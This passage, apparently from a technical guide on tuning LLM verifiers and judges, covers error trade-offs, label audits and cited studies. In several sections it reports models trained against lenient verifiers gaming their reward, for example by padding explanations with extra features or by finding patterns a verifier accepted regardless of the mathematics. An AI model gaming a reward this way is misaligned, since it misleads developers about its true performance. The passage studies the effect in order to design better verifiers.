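| LLM judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

At the end of training, the recall-only verifier gave a score of 0.974 on the test cases, but the true score was 0.692. The sufficiency verifier gave 0.940, against a true score of 0.667. In both cases, the model had learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three were decisive.

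"Recall" here refers to the features in one explanation, whereas a verifier's recall refers to the items it accepts. The incentive is the same, because the score penalises omissions but not wrong inclusions. The drop from the starting score is modest, and for the recall-only run it is small enough to be chance. The larger loss is the missed improvement, since training on the exact reward raised the average to 0.871.

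Random errors did about as much damage as the recall-only verifier, but they made the run look worse than it was, because the measured reward ended at 0.515, below the true score. The recall-only run would have looked nearly perfect to a developer. The paper estimates that, for the same amount of misranking in the training signal, verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too low, though the interval is wide, from 1.7 to 7.3.

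The verifier that checked only the decision was the extreme case of leniency. It passed nearly every answer because nearly every answer stated the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

F1 did not reveal the padding when the researchers tested the trained models on real, public access policies. The model trained on sufficiency cited almost everything. Its recall was 0.965, and its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of any version. It still had the highest F1, at 0.779, although the differences in F1 were within the margin of error.

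In one run with one judge, lenient scoring did no harm. Claude Haiku, the LLM judge, decided which features each explanation cited. Early in training, it gave an average score of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit this. But when they gave the judge pairs of explanations of known quality, it preferred the worse one only 9% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the sufficiency verifier in a similar test. The model trained on the judge's verdicts reached 0.865, level with the model trained on the exact reward. Group training subtracts the average score, so a judge can overrate every answer without misleading the model, as long as it ranks the answers correctly.

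The experiment is limited because it used only small models and an unusual task, and the size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier reduced performance by about 0.218 in the original runs but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later ones, which used different software and included a second model. The reduction was positive in all ten and clearly distinguishable from zero in seven. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. When the researchers repeated the recall-only run, performance fell by 0.122, more than it did with the sufficiency verifier in the matching setup.

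This effect was known before anyone trained models on verifiers of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the source of the earlier example about answer length, measured it for reward models, which imitate human preferences. There was no exact truth to compare with, so the paper used one learned reward model as the "gold" standard and optimised against imitations of it. The imitations' scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

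### A verifier that improved on the benchmark and failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that were meant to work well, unlike the recall-only verifier, which was deliberately bad. They started from rule-based checkers for maths answers, which almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 14% of correct ones on average. To recover these correct answers, they had a small language model recheck each rejected answer.

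Combining the rules with an ordinary model of 1.5 billion parameters raised recall on labelled answers by about three points, and precision stayed above 98%. A model trained with this combined verifier averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone, and longer training did not close the gap.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, partly because its prompt now included the question. The benchmark therefore favored the fine-tuned verifier, but the model being trained with it found patterns that it accepted regardless of the mathematics. The model's reward kept rising but stopped matching the verdicts of GPT-4o, which served as the reference, at about step 450, according to Gupta and Joshi. The best version saved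 during that run scored only 55.6%.

Precision and recall had both improved, so no metric computed on that benchmark would have revealed the problem. The benchmark contained ordinary answers, but the verifier was weak on answers that no model had yet been rewarded for writing. When Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on meaningless text, those that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool. Verifiers trained to give the verdict directly were much harder to fool, and one of them remained reliable in a training run.

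### How much noise training tolerates

The argument that verifier errors are tolerable rests largely on experiments with random noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, each with three tests. With some probability, they inverted every test result for a group of answers. They then used correct tests to score the trained model on 90 other problems. Its score stayed within one point of the score after noise-free training at every tested noise rate up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, but fell clearly at 40%.

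Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every result. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so at 20% noise it keeps its direction and 60% of its average strength. The factor 1 − 2p equals J when both error rates are p. Flipping verdicts individually distorts the comparisons between answers in a group. In two runs at a 10% rate, individual flips led to a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group flips and 0.884 for clean training.

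Plesner and colleagues claim no general threshold. Their 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a larger loss is possible. Some other models are more sensitive to noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

For someone loosening a prompt, a more important limit is that the experiment drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no kind of wrong answer passed reliably. A line added to a verifier prompt tends to make the verifier excuse the same feature every time. Tolerance of random flips is therefore weak evidence that a loosened prompt is safe to train on.

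The same paper includes two runs with language models as verifiers, which come closer to that situation. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. With the larger judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871, near the clean 0.900. With the smaller judge, which had lower precision, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, so high recall was clearly not enough to keep training from failing. But there was only one run with each judge, and the low precision may partly be a result of the failed training, because each judge graded a different model's answers and precision falls when a model gets worse.

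The paper warns against using its other sweep, which set the two error rates separately in 25 combinations, to judge whether precision matters more than recall. Gupta and Joshi cite the study for advice to put precision first. The best score was 0.878 with 5% misses and 50% wrong acceptances, and 0.896 with the rates swapped, but each combination had a single random seed. The program made two random decisions for each group of answers, one for misses and one for wrong acceptances. If only one error came up, every answer in the group got the same reward, so the group gave no information about correctness. If both came up, the rewards for the whole group were inverted. Swapping the two rates leaves the chance of each outcome unchanged, so any difference in score comes from luck or side effects of the setup.

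### Which error costs more

Rad and colleagues compared the two errors fairly, at J = 0.3. The model reached 16.0% with a verifier that missed 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and 14.6% with one that missed none and accepted 70% of the wrong ones. According to Arunkumar V and Gandhudi, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) injected both kinds of error at random on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found the reverse, that misses were more damaging.

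Starting accuracy might settle this, but the distinction between random and exploitable errors can't, because both studies used random errors. J/σ depends on the share of answers the verifier accepts, which in turn depends on the share that are correct. In Rad and colleagues' setting, about 13% of answers were correct at the start, which gives a J/σ of 1.55 for the verifier with only misses and 0.68 for the one with only wrong acceptances. The two values are equal at 50% correct and swap at 87%. Misses would therefore do more harm than wrong acceptances for a model that already solves most of its problems, and Huang and colleagues' base model solved 88% of GSM8K before training.

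This is an inference from a formula that assumes very large groups. In groups of eight, a verifier that rejects nearly everything leaves most groups with no accepted answer, and the advantage at 13% shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.25. The models in the two studies may also differ in ways that matter. An experiment that held J fixed and varied only the starting accuracy would test the idea. In Rad and colleagues' theory, too, misses slow the last stage of learning more. They present the figures 16.0 and 14.6 as support for this, but those figures suggest the opposite.

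The strongest evidence for repairing misses comes from real checkers. In a paper on a small verifier called TinyV, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model re-examine answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained model's average result rose from 51.82 to 54.46, close to the 2.3 points that Huang and colleagues gained in the same way. This is consistent with the findings above, because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers and have plenty of precision to spare, whereas an LLM judge that already accepts a third of wrong answers has little. The repair helped, but Xu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers their second verifier let through, so it is unclear how close the repair came to failing.

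The distinction between random and exploitable errors therefore explains why frequent noise did little harm to Plesner and colleagues' model, while a verifier with better benchmark scores ruined Huang and colleagues' model. It is less useful for prediction, because whether an error is exploitable depends on the model being trained as well as the verifier. A stronger model may find a shortcut that a weaker one never produced.

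### Drawing more answers

A system can also use a verifier without any training, by drawing many answers to a question and returning one that the verifier accepts. A language model can always generate more answers, but extra draws may not make up for a weak verifier.

They can't improve the precision of what comes back. Suppose each draw is correct with probability π, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate r and wrong ones at rate f. The first accepted answer is correct with probability

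πr / [πr + (1 − π)f],

which is simply the precision. The number of draws does not appear in it. More draws raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, and that is all they do.

On questions where 5% of draws are correct, physics prompts A and B have the precisions given earlier, 70% and 41%.

| Draws per question | A: returns an answer | A: returns a correct answer | B: returns an answer | B: returns a correct answer |
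|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4.5% | 11% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 48% | 34% | 70% | 28% |
| 50 | 96% | 68% | 99.7% | 41% |

The looser prompt is slightly ahead with one draw and behind with more. With 50 draws, its accuracy can rise no further, and nearly six in ten questions get a wrong answer.

Real questions vary in difficulty, and the problem is worse on hard ones. If a model can't solve a question at all, the verifier should reject every answer. Assuming independent errors, the chance that it has accepted at least one wrong answer after 50 draws is 64% under A and 97% under B, and each extra draw raises that chance.

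Two refinements do make use of extra draws. A system can collect all the accepted answers and return the most common one. This helps if correct answers agree with one another and wrong ones are scattered, but a verifier that accepts one particular mistake will let through many copies of it. Alternatively, the verifier can give a graded score, and the system can return the highest-scoring answer. With more draws, the winning score rises, so the outcome depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a system can reach depends on how the verifier behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Tests with few draws cannot predict this accuracy.

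Even a graded judge whose overall scores look respectable may be bad at choosing the best of several responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but choosing the top-scored response captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the correlation came from differences in response quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

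Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores about two-thirds of the time, so the choice between them was random. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has two scores, and loosening it gives more answers the higher one. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Some of that gain came from deliberately easy pairs, and direct comparison did not always help when the judge had to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

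## Choosing which error the tuning may not increase

The right balance between misses and wrong acceptances depends on what the verifier is for. A wrong acceptance can ruin a training run, but it may waste only a few seconds for someone using a search tool. A developer should choose the balance before first editing the prompt, because afterwards it is tempting to favour whichever measure went up. Defining a usable objective requires four decisions.

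1. Name the use: who acts on an acceptance, and what happens to a rejected item.
2. Price a wrong acceptance and a miss in the same unit, such as minutes of somebody's time.
3. Set a ceiling on one of the two errors.
4. Reduce the other error without breaking the ceiling.

Suppose the physics verifier grades homework. If it rejects a correct answer (a miss), the student appeals, which takes a teacher two minutes. If it accepts a wrong answer, the student learns the mistake, and correcting that later takes ten minutes, five times as long as the appeal. If the verifier instead picks out good answers for a teacher to read and use in class, a wrong acceptance wastes a minute of reading, while a miss loses a good answer, which might be worth ten minutes.

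### Pricing the two errors

The table below applies these weights to the 1,000 physics answers, using the true counts. Prompt C is the earlier edit that adds 15 correct answers and 15 wrong ones to prompt A's acceptances. The last three columns show the weighted error total under different weights.

| Prompt | Misses | Wrong acceptances | Miss 1, wrong acceptance 5 | Both 1 | Miss 10, wrong acceptance 1 |
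|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 14 | 100 | 44 | 314 |
| B | 24 | 49 | 269 | 73 | 289 |
| C | 15 | 29 | 160 | 44 | 179 |

Prompt A is best for homework and prompt C for finding good answers, and they tie when both errors are equally bad. B is never the best, because C makes fewer errors of both kinds. If a miss were more than about 45 times as bad as a wrong acceptance, accepting all 1,000 answers would be better than using any of the three prompts.

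The same comparison works for any edit that only adds acceptances. Let s be the share of correct items in the newly accepted set. The edit lowers the total cost if

s > (price of a wrong acceptance) / (price of a wrong acceptance + price of a miss).

For the change from A to B, s is 6/41, or 15%, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 5.8 times as harmful as a wrong acceptance. At a base rate of 5%, B accepts about 48 more wrong items for each correct item it recovers, so a miss would have to be about 48 times as harmful.

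### What each score rewards

Every benchmark score has a threshold of this kind built in, even if the developer hasn't considered how much each kind of error matters. The table shows how large s must be for an edit to raise each score. It also shows what a verifier would score by accepting everything when 30% of items are correct. Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance. F-beta is a version of F1 that weights recall more if beta is above 1 and precision more if it is below 1.

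| Score | Rises if s exceeds | Score for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 100% |
| Accuracy, or plain agreement | 50% | 30% |
| F1 | half the current F1 | 0.46 |
| F2 | a fifth of the current F2 | 0.68 |
| F0.5 | four-fifths of the current F0.5 | 0.35 |
| Youden's J | the base rate | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | a value between the base rate and 50% | 0 |

Wrong acceptances don't affect recall, so loosening the verifier can't lower it. Accuracy weights wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, which makes it a poor guide when correct items are rare. If only 5% of items are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate.

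The F1 threshold takes a few lines to derive. F1 is 2T/D, where T is the number of correct acceptances and D is the number of acceptances plus the number of correct items. Adding n acceptances, of which a share s are correct, changes it to

(2T + 2sn) / (D + n).

This is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2s, so F1 rises only if 2s is larger than the old F1. Suppose the verifier gives each item an accurate probability of being correct. Accepting a rejected item then raises the expected F1 if the item's probability is above half the current F1. At the maximum no such item is left, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this result and a more general version for scores that are not probabilities in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

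The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the verifier can reach, so it cannot exceed 50%, and it falls as the verifier gets worse. With a best F1 of 0.9, the threshold is 45%, which treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a wrong acceptance. With a best F1 of 0.5, the threshold is 25% and a miss is treated as three times as bad; with 0.1, it is 5% and 19 times as bad. Tuning for F1 therefore leads weaker verifiers to accept more doubtful items, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is in practice.

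In the extreme case, the verifier cannot tell items apart and gives each one a probability equal to the base rate π. Accepting everything then yields an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The threshold is half of that, π/(1 + π), which is below π, so every item clears it. Lipton and colleagues show that, at any base rate above zero, a useless classifier maximises its expected F1 by accepting everything. That F1 can look respectable if most items are correct. In the sample of merge resolutions described at the start, 80% were correct and the judge had an F1 of 0.91, but accepting all twenty would have scored 0.89.

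The threshold also depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being correct may be worth accepting if every other item is less likely to be correct. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 33%, so the same item should be rejected. If the threshold were based on how much each type of error matters, the decision would be the same in both batches.

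Selecting a judge by F1 can favor one that accepts more failed runs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a web task, including one from the WebVoyager benchmark. On 140 runs with human labels, switching that judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut wrong acceptances from 45% of failed runs to 10%, but raised misses from 24% of successful runs to 44%. Accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.70 and kappa from 0.31 to 0.43, but F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.69, so a team selecting by F1 would have kept the GPT-4o version.

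### Code review, where attention is scarce

An automated code reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on possible bugs. A wrong acceptance here is a false alarm.

OpenAI tuned its own reviewer for precision ahead of recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the team argues that people bypass a noisy or slow tool even when it is technically sound, and says that it accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for developers' trust. The value of a comment, in its formula, is

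P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Setting this to zero gives the probability above which a comment is worth posting:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to twenty minutes. A bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 38% sure, and a security hole that would take ten hours to fix is worth reporting at 5%. A typo that would take five minutes to fix is never worth reporting, because checking the comment takes longer than fixing the typo. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about comments that are correct but merely stylistic. Because no single setting suits every project, developers can adjust the balance between missed problems and false alarms through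 written instructions.

Engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change. More than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. These figures suggest that most comments are worth reading, but they come from the company that makes the tool. They are also only indirect evidence of precision, because an engineer may ignore a real bug or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer. The figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

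*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be lost by pushing for recall. It tested language-model reviewers on 174 code changes, each containing a bug that was later found and fixed. Another language model classified every comment as a hit on the known bug, some other valid suggestion, or noise. One reviewer read each change once, while the other went back over its work with instructions to look for bugs it had missed.

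| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Share of comments that are useful | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, told to find missed bugs | 32.8% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to find missed bugs | 27.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

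For GPT-5.2, these percentages work out to ten more bugs found and about 160 more noise comments. If dismissing a noise comment takes five minutes, engineers spend about 80 minutes on noise for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini adds about 35 noise comments per extra bug, which would take nearly three hours to dismiss.

With the more insistent reviewer, GPT-5.2 made fewer comments overall but more useless ones. Its precision and F1 still rose, because this precision counts only hits on the one known bug as correct and treats both valid suggestions and noise as errors. All the standard scores improved, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the increase in useless comments. The exchange rate is approximate, because the two reviewers differed in more than strictness and a model decided what was noise.

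False alarms take up engineers' time and can also lead them to stop reading the comments. The one-pass reviewer found 47 bugs and the insistent one found 57, but that gain would disappear if the extra noise led just 18% of engineers to stop reading. Each false alarm can therefore do more harm as the number grows. A fixed penalty per error doesn't capture this, so a ceiling on false alarms works better.

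A benchmark that counts only catches does not penalize false alarms, so a reviewer can score well by listing enough complaints to include the right one. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs their reviewer caught with different amounts of computation, and note that this test does not show whether any new findings are correct. The problem was already known from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and more trivial complaints.

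McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer, scored each for quality, added a bonus for every problem it raised, and kept the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, so users could choose a balance without retraining the model. The researchers did not know which balance would best help people produce training data, because collecting data and training a separate model at each setting was too expensive.

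### When a miss costs more

Some uses justify a looser verifier. Pereira and colleagues recommend the insistent reviewer for security audits, where one overlooked flaw can outweigh days of wasted checking. A looser verifier can also serve as a cheap first filter before a careful second check. If the second check costs ten cents and losing a correct item costs five dollars, a miss is 50 times as expensive as a wrong acceptance. At that ratio, even prompt B beats prompt A at a 5% base rate. The ratio holds only if the second check happens and catches the errors.

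Legal work can call for the opposite choice. For *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026), a team from LangChain and the legal-AI company Harvey had models judge 2,348 pass-or-fail criteria. The team considered false passes worse because a lawyer can review a failed criterion but may not check a passed one. Quinn and colleagues also regard false passes as the error that matters in deployment.

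Trivedy and colleagues then used a program to tune the prompt of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, to reduce false passes. The false-pass rate fell from 10.7% to 9.5%. They don't report how the false-fail rate changed, so the model may have become stricter without becoming more accurate. The 1.2-point drop is also small compared with the disagreement between Claude Opus 4.7, which supplied the reference labels, and GPT-5.5, which agreed with it on 95.7% of the criteria.

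The legal team's reasoning suggests a useful default, which is to limit the error that nobody will catch later. Code review is an exception. OpenAI limits false alarms there, even though engineers see every one and nobody sees the missed bugs, because too many false alarms would stop engineers from reading the comments at all.

OpenAI reverses this priority for the automated checks that grade code during training. According to Trębacz and colleagues, those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. A training check accepts code as correct, so a false alarm counts as a miss and an overlooked bug as a wrong acceptance. OpenAI thus limits wrong acceptances in both settings, although they are false alarms in the first and overlooked bugs in training. This fits Arunkumar V and Gandhudi's finding that models learn to exploit verifiers that give too much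 credit.

### Where verifiers start

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers on one model's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500. The rule-based checker made 52 misses (10.4%) and no wrong acceptances, while the language-model verifier made 81 misses (16.2%) and 168 wrong acceptances (33.6%).

These percentages from Gupta and Joshi's survey were quoted earlier as rates among correct and wrong answers, but they are shares of all 500 answers, so the true rates must be higher. At least 81 of the answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the language model accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones. By the same reasoning, it rejected at least 24% of the correct answers.

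Loosening can fail even for a rule-based checker, which has the most room to loosen. When Cai and colleagues let a small language model overturn some of the rule checker's rejections during training, the trained model's average score fell for three of the four models they tried.

Judges of web agents start in very different places. Rosset and colleagues report these rates on their 140 runs, where the Universal Verifier is their own design and WebJudge is another existing judge:

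| Judge | Underlying model | Misses, as a share of successful runs | Wrong acceptances, as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 24% | 45% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 33% | 22% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% |

Changing the model shifted the balance of errors as much as a major prompt edit might. A developer who loosened WebVoyager's prompt to suit GPT-5.2 and later returned to GPT-4o could end up with a judge that passes most failed runs. A developer who changes models can keep the same objective but needs to recheck the prompt and its error rates.

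### Setting the ceiling

When it is hard to estimate how much harm each error does, it may be easier to agree on a maximum acceptable rate for one of them. The Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics sets that limit and then minimizes the rate of the other error.

Rosset and colleagues gave an AI agent a rule of this kind for tuning their verifier's prompts. The agent had to maximise kappa without increasing the wrong-acceptance rate, and the system automatically undid any change that raised that rate. The agent levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 when it started from blank prompts, compared with about 0.7 for a human expert. It surpassed the expert when it started from the expert's best prompts, so kappa could still improve under the limit on wrong acceptances.

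Banning any increase in wrong acceptances is stricter than the relative harm of the two errors usually justifies. It would rule out prompt C even when a miss is ten times as harmful as a wrong acceptance. The ban is also sensitive to chance on a small benchmark. The set has at most 140 failed runs, so one changed verdict among them moves the wrong-acceptance rate by at least 0.7 points, which may be enough to discard a good edit.

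A team that knows what precision its users need can calculate the ceiling instead. With base rate π and recall r, precision stays at or above P if the wrong-acceptance rate is no higher than

πr(1 − P) / [(1 − π)P].

For 80% precision and 90% recall, this gives a limit of 9.6% on the physics benchmark, where 30% of answers are correct, but only 1.2% in a setting where 5% are. Prompt B, at 7%, is well below the first limit and far above the second. The calculation should therefore use the base rate of the setting where the verifier will be used.

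A weighting of the two errors, or a ceiling on one of them, is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. On the faulty physics labels, even F0.5, which favours precision, ranks prompt B above prompt A, by 0.930 to 0.921. A ceiling that allowed no increase in wrong acceptances would have stopped prompt B, because the count under these labels rises from 13 to 21. All eight additional answers have errors other than a wrong unit. If the new line had let through only answers with the wrong unit, which these labels mark as correct, the count would not have risen and the ceiling would not have stopped prompt B.

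## Sorting real misses from wrong labels

A miss is a reason to change the prompt only if the answer really is correct. On the physics benchmark, 34 of prompt A's 64 misses were label errors, and the verifier was right to reject those answers. Developers should look for label errors before editing the prompt, because a prompt loosened to fit wrong labels will lead the verifier to accept those answers, which will then no longer appear in the list of misses.

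### How to audit the labels

1. Freeze the prompt. List every item where its verdict differs from the label, in either direction, and add a random sample of items where the two agree.
2. Shuffle the list, and hide the label, the verdict and the verifier's reasoning from the reviewers.
3. Ask two reviewers to judge each item independently against a written standard, as "correct", "wrong" or "ambiguous".
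4. Have each reviewer write down the reason in a sentence.
5. Bring in a third person where the two disagree. If the standard does not decide the case, record the item as ambiguous.
6. Compare the results with the labels. Correct the wrong labels, withdraw the ambiguous items, and search the rest of the benchmark for the same faults.
7. Rescore every earlier prompt on the corrected benchmark.

Only misses that remain after the corrections can justify a looser prompt.

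Reviewers who know that an item is labeled "correct" tend to look for reasons it might be correct, and reviewers who have read the verifier's argument tend to check the argument instead of the item. Hiding the label and the argument avoids this, but reviewers still need enough evidence to judge the item, which can be more than the verifier had. Shahidi and colleagues asked two teams of engineers to judge 56 code changes from the title, summary and code alone. For the 36 changes that had failed hidden tests, 54% of the engineers' ratings were "correct" and 36% were "undecidable". If these engineers had been auditing labels, they would have overturned many that were right. They needed to run the code or see what the tests checked.

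The "ambiguous" option is for items that the standard doesn't settle. For example, whether "3 m/s" matches a key of "3.2 m/s" depends on the rounding rule. If reviewers have to choose between correct and wrong, the label depends on who reviewed the item, and a developer may later write an instruction to match that label. Withdrawn items belong on a separate list, since similar ones will come up when the verifier is in use and somebody should know whether it tends to accept or reject them.

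Written reasons make the cause of an error easier to find. Once a dozen notes on the physics answers mention a wrong unit, someone can search for mismatched units in all the answers that the script labelled. That search finds all 35 label errors, including the one that was never on prompt A's list of misses because prompt A accepted the answer.

Rescoring can bring back a prompt that the developer had discarded, as it would bring back prompt A in the physics example.

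The workload is manageable. Prompt A's verdicts differ from the labels on 77 answers, and adding a sample of 50 where they agree brings the total to 127. If two reviewers each check every answer at four minutes apiece, they would need about 17 hours in total, and physics exercises should go faster.

### Why checking only the misses flatters the verifier

If reviewers inspect only the items where a verifier disagrees with the label, every label they correct turns one of its errors into a success, so its agreement with the labels can rise but not fall. Wrong labels that the verifier agrees with stay in the benchmark and still count as successes.

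Suppose the physics developer has already switched to prompt B and then audits its 31 misses. Seven of them are wrong-unit answers with a bad label, and the reviewers correct those labels. Another 28 wrong-unit answers also have bad labels, but B accepts them, so they aren't among its misses and their labels stay uncorrected. The table compares this with an audit of prompt A's misses, assuming again that B accepts everything A accepted.

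| Labels used | F1 of prompt A | F1 of prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.876 | 0.921 |
| After an audit of B's misses | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| After an audit of A's misses | 0.926 | 0.885 |
| All correct | 0.925 | 0.883 |

Auditing B's misses raises both scores by a point, so B still wrongly leads even though two people checked every miss. Auditing A's misses ranks the prompts correctly, but only because A happened to disagree with 34 of the 35 wrong labels. Listing the disagreements of every prompt under comparison, not just the current favourite's, would also have worked here, but it would still miss any error that all the prompts share.

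A random sample of agreements can reveal cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong. For a loosened prompt, the most useful agreements to sample are the accepted answers labeled "correct". Prompt B has 304 of these, and 28 of those answers are wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain four or five of the wrong answers on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. A sample of 50 from all 948 of B's agreements would contain one or two on average, and none about a fifth of the time, because most of those agreements are rejections of plainly wrong answers.

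The sample also gives an estimate of how many wrong labels remain. If five of the 50 sampled labels are wrong, the best estimate is that about 30 of the 304 are, with a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 65. If none are wrong, the true share could still be as high as 6%. To estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark, the developer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size, since the disagreements are far more likely than the agreements to have wrong labels.

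### An audit that changed the ranking

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited the labels used to test fact verifiers, which decide whether a document supports a statement. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 existing benchmarks, had four language models judge each one, and kept only those where at least one model disagreed with the label. A smaller model, given three separate prompts, then checked whether the argument against the label was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. This left 344 examples for people to read, about a fifth of the total.

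Two of the paper's authors examined each of these. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 examples), 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%) and 68 cases where the label was right and the model wrong. One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on whether "1000" is an acceptable way to report "1000.3". The two authors initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, and the team revised some annotations in a second round.

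The researchers made a benchmark called ClearFacts by correcting the wrong labels and moving the ambiguous examples to a separate set, GrayFacts. Correcting the benchmark moved MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact verification, from second place to fifth among the nine models compared. The ranking uses the average of two F1 values, one for each label.

| Model | Before the audit | On ClearFacts |
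|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

A team choosing a verifier from the original scores would have preferred MiniCheck to three models that did better on the cleaned set. But the size of the change is uncertain, because the annotators reviewed only disagreements and saw the dissenting model's reasoning. When MiniCheck was right and the label was wrong, they reviewed the example only if one of the four general-purpose models also disagreed with the label. MiniCheck gained less from the corrections than any other model. It may have been matching bad labels, or the annotators may never have seen the examples where it correctly disagreed with the label. Auditing some agreements would have helped to distinguish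 these explanations.

As a precaution, Seo and colleagues left the four models that selected the examples out of the ranking, but models with similar tendencies remained. The effect of selection is clearest on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels and MiniCheck scored 30.9. Random guessing would score several times higher than 9.4. The researchers suspect that the source benchmarks treat doubtful cases differently. A simpler explanation is that an example could enter GrayFacts only if a model much like o1 had disagreed with its label.

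The selection also affects which label errors the audit could find. All four selecting models called at least three-quarters of the GrayFacts statements supported, so they lean towards acceptance. Most of the corrections also went in that direction, from "not supported" to "supported". The opposite error, an unsupported statement labelled "supported", is the kind that leads a developer to loosen a prompt. Models that lean towards acceptance are likely to agree with such labels and leave them in place.

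Seo and colleagues warn that the combined figure of 16% bad examples isn't an estimate for fact-verification benchmarks in general. They had filtered the examples beforehand and balanced the two labels, and nobody read the other 1,405 examples.

### Wrong labels that push the other way

The physics example has wrong answers labeled "correct". A benchmark can also have correct answers labeled "wrong", and a developer who trusts those labels will tighten the prompt.

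| Label error | A good verdict | How the benchmark counts it | Edit it encourages | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, label "correct" | Reject | Miss | Loosening | Precision |
| Correct item, label "wrong" | Accept | Wrong acceptance | Tightening | Recall |

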